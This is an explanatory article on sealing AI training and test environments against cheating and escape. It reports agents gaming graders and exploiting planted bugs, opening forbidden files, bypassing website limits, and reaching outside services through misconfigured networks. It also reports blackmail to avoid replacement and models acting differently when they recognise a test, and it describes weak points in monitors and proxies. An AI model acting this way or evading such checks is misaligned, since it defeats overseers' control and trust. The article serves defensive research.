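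The log must include random choices. ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State* warns that restoring the physics doesn't restore the random number generators, so a developer has to reset those separately. A mock office may also depend on the current time or on replies from another service, so the log must include these too.

Worlds simulated by neural networks are the hardest to replay. PyTorch, the software that runs many of them, does not guarantee identical results when different routines perform the same calculation. A developer can save the network's replies and reuse them, but the replay then checks only the parts of the world that ordinary code computes.

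When exact replay is impossible, a developer can save every state and check one step at a time. For each step, the program loads the state before it, applies the logged action and compares the result with the next saved state, allowing a small difference. This keeps rounding errors from building up over the episode, and a value that jumps from 3 to 40 still stands out. But an agent that can write directly to the state could move a crate by slightly less than the permitted difference at every step. With a tolerance of a hundredth of a millimetre, that adds up to almost a centimetre over 1,000 steps.

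### A reward based on a signed record

Replay works well when the permitted actions are a short list of pushes or chess moves. It is less useful in a command-line task, where permitted and forbidden actions go through the same shell. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, describes another approach, published in November by a small company called Cygnux Labs. The reward depends on a record of what the agent did as well as on the final state, and a program outside the agent's reach signs each entry with a secret key:

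1. The agent sends every command to the harness, and the signer records it before it runs. When the command ends, the harness stops every process the agent started, so nothing can continue unrecorded.
2. Web requests go to a program called the *egress door*, which has each one signed and forwards none of them. A packet filter blocks all other traffic except to the task's own services.
3. If the agent opens a forbidden file, the operating system reports this to a sensor, and the signer records it.
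4. At the end, the harness adds the final state of the task's services, along with the services' own logs.
5. A verifier without a network connection checks the signatures and computes the reward. The agent scores 1 only if it met every requirement, and any gap in the record means a score of 0.

The verifier computes the reward from the signed record and never reads the transcript, so anyone who has the record can compute the reward again. If a task asks the agent for a report, the verifier checks the report's required lines against the record. Opening a forbidden file counts the same however the agent phrased the command, because the verifier doesn't search commands for suspicious words.

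The sensor is a weak point because it runs inside the agent's container. It has administrator rights and the agent doesn't, so it is safe only while the agent can't gain those rights. A signature shows only that nobody changed an entry after it was signed. If an agent exploited a bug in one of the task's services to produce a false state, that state would be signed like any other.

### Cheats that a grader must reject

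Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs honest solutions and scripted cheats through the same harness a model would use. A task passes this *release gate* only if every honest solution scores 1 and every cheat scores 0. The three released tasks have four honest solutions and 40 cheats between them. Most of the cheats complete the task correctly but add one violation, so only the violation can explain a score of 0.

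In one task, the agent writes code that sorts version numbers, then reports whether the code passed its tests. One of the 17 tests contradicts the written rules, so a correct program fails it and an honest report has to include the failure. The scripted cheats include printing a fake test summary, deleting the failing test, and reporting success without running anything.

The gate covers only cheats that somebody has thought of. In another task, a script that stored a secret backwards in a file scored 1 until Ghosh corrected the grader. Each newly found loophole becomes another scripted cheat, and the task gets a new version number.

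That other task asks the agent to replace a leaked key for a billing service without opening a file of other services' secrets. Three Claude models attempted it eight times each. They then attempted a version with an extra paragraph that restated the rule and listed the files they could search.

| Model | Opened the file, original | Opened the file, rule restated | Met every requirement, original | Met every requirement, rule restated |
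|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The agents usually left the file out of their earlier searches, then opened it while searching the whole project for copies of the old key, often as a final check. They weren't looking for secrets. Some removed the file from the search results, but only after the search had opened it. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this, and a person reading the transcript might have thought the agent was just being careful.

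The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001), although eight episodes are too few to establish it for Sonnet or Opus alone. The added paragraph reminded the agents of the rule at the right moment and made clear that a search counts as opening a file, but we can't tell from this experiment which of these helped.

The method has had little testing. Its developer ran all the tests, and one of the three released tasks is a copy of another with the extra paragraph added. Eighteen more tasks are available only on request. In 127 episodes on eight tasks, Opus took no shortcut that a grader would have rewarded, but only 16 of those episodes were on a released task. Nobody has reported training a model against these graders, which would test them for loopholes far more persistently.

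### Hostile testing before training

Writing cheats by hand is impractical for a developer with thousands of training environments, so Xiaomi used an agent to look for them. The process was a cycle of attack and repair like BenchJack's. The researchers first removed leftover solutions, deleted later versions of the code from each project's history and blocked network access. They then gave a "hack agent" examples of cheating from earlier training and told it to look for more.

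The hack agent found many routes that Xiaomi's cleaning had missed. Xiaomi closed these and ran the agent again, repeating the process until the agent couldn't find a working exploit in any environment. The model in training could still find others, because it makes far more attempts and improves as it goes, so Xiaomi also audited the model's work throughout training.

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that confirmed cheating stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout training and that the coding grader gave confirmed cheats no reward. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, 2 percent of which is about 500. The figure leaves out cheating the audits missed. The published examples all involve copying. In one, a model asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest installed a newer version and read the developers' fix.

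*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another language model, describes three layers of protection. Developers clean each environment before use, block certain commands while the agent works, and audit its actions afterwards. When a command is blocked, the agent receives an explanation and can continue with the task. The blocking rules come from cheats the developers have already seen, so a new method may get past them until an audit finds it. Before release, their coding graders must also pass a minimal check by accepting the reference solution and rejecting an attempt that does nothing.

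### Planting a flaw to see who uses it

Audits depend on someone recognising a cheat. Roth and colleagues, who added file tools to text games, avoid this dependence by planting flaws whose use a program can detect. For each flaw, they define a function h(o, a) that equals 1 if action a, taken after observation o, uses the flaw, and 0 otherwise.

The games contain four kinds of planted loophole: a file with the answer, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's private instructions, and a file that changes what the opponent sees. The agent can read the faulty code. In Wordle, for example, the bug lets the agent enter a guess that is too short, and the game fills in the rest from the secret word, so a one-letter guess reveals the other four letters.

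Each model played five series of three games in every setting. The table gives the percentage of series in which it used the flaw at least once:

| Model | Answer file | Bug | Reading instructions | Changing opponent's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
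| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |

The averages hide large differences. Gemini used the bugs least but changed the opponent's view far more often than any other model, so a test with only one kind of flaw would have given a misleading ranking. All these models are older than the current leading ones.

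The program can detect that a model used a flaw, but not whether the model did so intentionally. In Minesweeper, the planted bug reveals the mines if a player uncovers the same square twice, which a careless player might do by mistake. In Tower of Hanoi, the bug permits a larger disk on a smaller one, and a weak player might try that without knowing about the bug. Such accidents may partly explain why models that never opened the answer file have high figures for bug use. A model can also open a file out of curiosity, and the models were told in the prompt that they could use the file system.

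Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think many cases were deliberate. In their reasoning, some models described a bug and planned to exploit it. And when models played ten games of Wordle in a row, those that cheated once almost always cheated again. The reasoning is better evidence than the repeated cheating, because a model that had misunderstood a rule would also keep breaking it.

Cheating rates also depend on how easy the flaw is to find. Qwen and Kimi opened the Wordle answer file every time when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to find it themselves. Harder games generally led to more cheating. Forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it, and threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference.

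A developer can plant a flaw that takes several deliberate steps to use, so that an agent is less likely to use it by accident. In the hardest version of the Wordle test, the answer was encrypted and the key was in another folder, so an agent had to find both and decrypt the file. Fewer agents managed this, but a low rate of use in such a test may mean only that the agents couldn't find the flaw.

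## Why realistic worlds are harder to seal

A realistic simulated office needs connections to services outside it, unlike a Wordle game with a few planted files. An agent learning a programmer's job has to install software from a package server, log in to accounts, look things up on the web and pass work to other agents. Each of these services stores data, so an agent can leave something there for itself or another agent to find later.

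Resetting the world doesn't remove what an agent leaves in such a service, because `reset` restores only the data the simulator controls. If every episode uses the same package server, a file uploaded in one episode is still there in the next. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another shared state through a package service they were allowed to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

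Developers can't simply remove these services. 程 (2026) points out in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that leading models need practice at finding information, operating websites and using software. Without such tasks, their training would not resemble their later work.

### Live, frozen, mock and generated services

Suppose an agent in a simulated office has to buy packing tape from a supplier's website. The developer can supply the website in four ways:

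| Kind of service | Realism | Main cost | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Complete | Fees, repairing damage, and results that vary from day to day | Real orders, accounts and other people's data |
| Frozen copy | Good for reading, but forms and logins usually don't work | Collecting, storing and indexing the pages | Nothing, if the copy is read-only |
| Mock | Good for the operations that developers have built | Programming and maintaining each service | The mock's own database, which `reset` can restore |
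| Generated on demand | Covers almost any request, but replies may contradict one another | Running a language model for every reply | Possibly the facts, if the conversation is the only record |

On the live website, the agent may actually buy the tape. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic found Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, and that the company has cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. 程 lists other cases from the summer of 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website during a test and changed the site's database. In ten rounds of testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 unauthorised actions online.

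A live service also makes results hard to compare. Between two models' attempts, the supplier may run out of tape or redesign its checkout, or somebody may publish the answer to a test question.

A frozen copy of the web gives every agent the same pages. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI now uses one when training its most advanced models. The models can search and browse a large collection of pages that OpenAI saved and indexed in advance. In such a copy, the agent could compare tape prices but probably couldn't order any tape, because a saved page has no working shop behind it. It also couldn't follow a link to a page that nobody had saved.

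A mock shop can take an order and reduce its own stock. Ghosh's signed environment, for example, includes a mock cloud service in a separate container, and its network exit accepts some messages and responds as if it had sent them. But the agent can't learn to request a refund unless someone has programmed the mock shop to handle refunds.

A language model can improvise the refund page, but it may confirm the refund without recording it, as language models often did when they simulated tools.

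A developer can combine these methods. The agent could read about suppliers in a frozen copy of the web, order from a mock shop, and exchange emails with a language model that plays the supplier. The order would exist only in a database that the developer can inspect and reset. But the pieces have to agree. If the frozen catalogue lists tape at £3 and the mock shop charges £5, the agent faces a contradiction that the real world wouldn't contain.

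### OpenAI's move to offline training

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by strengthening isolation and adding monitoring, but this didn't fully close its training environment. On September 20, an agent working on a search task contacted an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

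In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced what it called an offline world. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out the wider policy of training frontier models without live internet access. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits what the model can do, a virtual machine around it, and a network boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Monitoring software alerts the security team and stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

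OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The order takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. In the September case, this would have helped only once someone or something had noticed the problem and given the order.

Even this arrangement isn't completely sealed. 程 reports that OpenAI considers full physical isolation impractical for now, because the company needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments.

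OpenAI restores realism at a later stage, when its employees use a new model for ordinary work before its public release. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. It then relies more on those results, on monitoring and on software that checks risky actions.

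This order lets OpenAI keep the tightest isolation around models that haven't finished safety training. But it also means a model trains in a world without live access and gets that access only afterward, so OpenAI has to use the earlier tests to predict how the model will behave in conditions it hasn't encountered.

### What a list of permitted destinations misses

A common compromise is to let the agent reach only sites on an approved list. A program called a *proxy* receives each network request and forwards it only if the destination is on the list. This can keep an agent off a site with published answers, but the same address often serves both harmless and harmful requests.

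If the supplier's website is on the list, the agent can use it to:

1. read the price of tape;
2. order 5,000 rolls;
3. post a product review that contains the answer to its task;
4. read a review that another agent posted earlier.

All four requests go to the same destination. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy can identify which site the agent is contacting but not whether it is reading a price or posting a review. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge this gap in SplitBench, whose proxy also approves destinations rather than individual operations.

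A stricter proxy can decrypt each request and apply rules to it, such as letting the agent view products but not order or post. This gives tighter control, but the proxy then has to read private traffic, including passwords, which makes it a more valuable target. Somebody also has to write rules for every site and revise them when the site changes.

Blocking every request that looks like a write may not be enough, because a site can store what people search for. Anthropic found an example while investigating Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes shopping sites that automatically create a lasting page for a search, even if no product matches. Just by searching, agents had left pages that later agents could find.

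The safest permitted service is one the developer controls. A package server can hold a fixed set of packages, allow only downloads, and run as a separate copy for each episode. An agent then can't leave a file on the server for another agent unless it finds a flaw in the server. But running thousands of copies takes more memory and storage, and an agent that needs a missing package will fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

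The agent's connection to its own model also needs to be restricted. Companies that provide models over the internet often offer file storage and web search through the same interface. An agent with full access to that interface could reach the web without using the proxy, or save files where a later run could read them. By default, SplitBench therefore forwards only requests to run the model.

Restrictions like these can make a benchmark harder, but the effect measured in SplitBench was small. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 tasks in each of two runs with the original setup, and 140 and 134 with SplitBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 with the original setup, and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. The comparison covers only tasks that the researchers could convert, so it excludes those that depend most on running services.

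### How well models recognise a test

Sealing a world can also make it look artificial. A mock office might contain only twelve emails, all about the same problem, and a frozen copy of the web has no news from the past month. A model that detects these signs may infer that it is in a test.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which ones were tests. The score, AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below the human score of 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when an agent was using tools than when the test was a chat.

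The researchers asked the models directly whether each transcript was a test, so the scores don't show how often the question would come up unprompted while a model is working. The scores also come from models that are well over a year old. Newer models may be better at recognizing tests, though newer tests may also be harder to recognize.

The BrowseComp investigation found two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, after searching for an answer without success, began to suspect on its own that such an oddly specific question came from a benchmark. It identified the benchmark, found its public code and decrypted the answers. In nine other cases, it came across a leaked answer during an ordinary search.

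These 11 cases made up 0.87 percent of the questions in a multi-agent setup, compared with a rate of 0.24 percent for a single agent. They barely affected the score, but they show how recognising a test and having open web access can combine. A model that recognises a test can't look up the answer if the test is sealed, and a model with web access has less reason to look for an answer key if the question seems to come from an ordinary user. Anthropic didn't consider this an alignment failure, because the instructions had not limited where the model could search.

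### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without acting differently. Several experiments suggest that recognition does matter, though they provide different kinds of evidence.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded it was in a test.

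That is a large difference, but the researchers didn't choose what the model believed in each run, so some other feature of its reasoning could have influenced both the belief and the blackmail.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested the cause more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and tested them in more than 180 simulated environments. The rate of covert actions by o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, awareness of a test reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them, so they couldn't rule out that recognizing the tests explained part of the improvement.

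Counting how often a model mentions a test is only a partial check, because the model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reports that the model mentioned being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside the network that represented the idea of a fake or test situation, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

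For *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to change its behaviour when it recognised a test. It added type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in normal use. The researchers then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal activity as it worked. With this change, the model wrote code as if it were in normal use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

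This could let developers keep a world closed while reducing the effect of its artificial appearance. However, the researchers had trained the model to have this habit, and type hints are harmless. The same method might miss a different internal sign of recognition or change something else that affects the model's behavior.

### The case for realism

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers can't use its test results to predict how it will behave once deployed. A realistic world gives the model fewer reasons to change its behaviour. It also includes ordinary distractions, such as unrelated emails and half-finished files, that might cause mistakes in real use.

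An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often models compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. The difference may depend on whether the model recognizes the test, or the instructions may have told it to behave more carefully. Either way, developers need to reproduce the software around the model as well as the files and websites it sees.

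A developer can get some of this realism without opening a connection. One of OpenAI's tests reconstructs recorded sessions from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how a new model tends to behave. The recordings include real requests and clutter. But once the new model does something the original didn't, the recording doesn't contain the result, so the developer has to stop the test or simulate what happens next.

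Realism has diminishing returns. Removing an obvious clue, such as a company called Example Corp, is easier than building a believable history for every employee, customer and supplier. Even with those histories, a model may notice that an opportunity to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. Developers who repeatedly train models in worlds with the same clues may also teach them to look for signs of a test.

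### The case for telling the model

A developer who wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to hide the test. They can tell the model that the shop is simulated, list the permitted tools and forbid looking up published solutions. A clear rule reduced cheating in the 22-model study of hacking puzzles. It also addresses the objection to the chess experiment that nobody had told the models to leave the files alone.

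If developers often present invented emergencies as real, a model may also learn to doubt real ones. An agent that discovers a dangerous fault in a factory might dismiss it as another test. Developers may need a model to believe them when they say a situation is real, and it is less likely to do so if such statements are often false.

Telling an agent that its world is simulated is dangerous if the agent can reach real systems. Suppose a developer says that every computer the agent can reach is part of a hacking exercise, but a mistake in the network rules leaves a real company's server within reach. An agent that believes the developer has no reason to avoid attacking that server. The instructions should therefore name the permitted targets, and the network should block everything else.

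Telling a model that it is being tested is a poor way to find out whether it would blackmail somebody, since the experiments suggest that knowing about the test can suppress the behaviour. For such tests, a developer could tell the model that some of its tasks are simulations without saying which ones, much as a shop may tell its staff that some customers are inspectors. The developer would make no false statement to the model and could use mock services to keep any harm inside the test. This works only if the simulated tasks look enough like the real ones, so the developer still has to build a realistic world.
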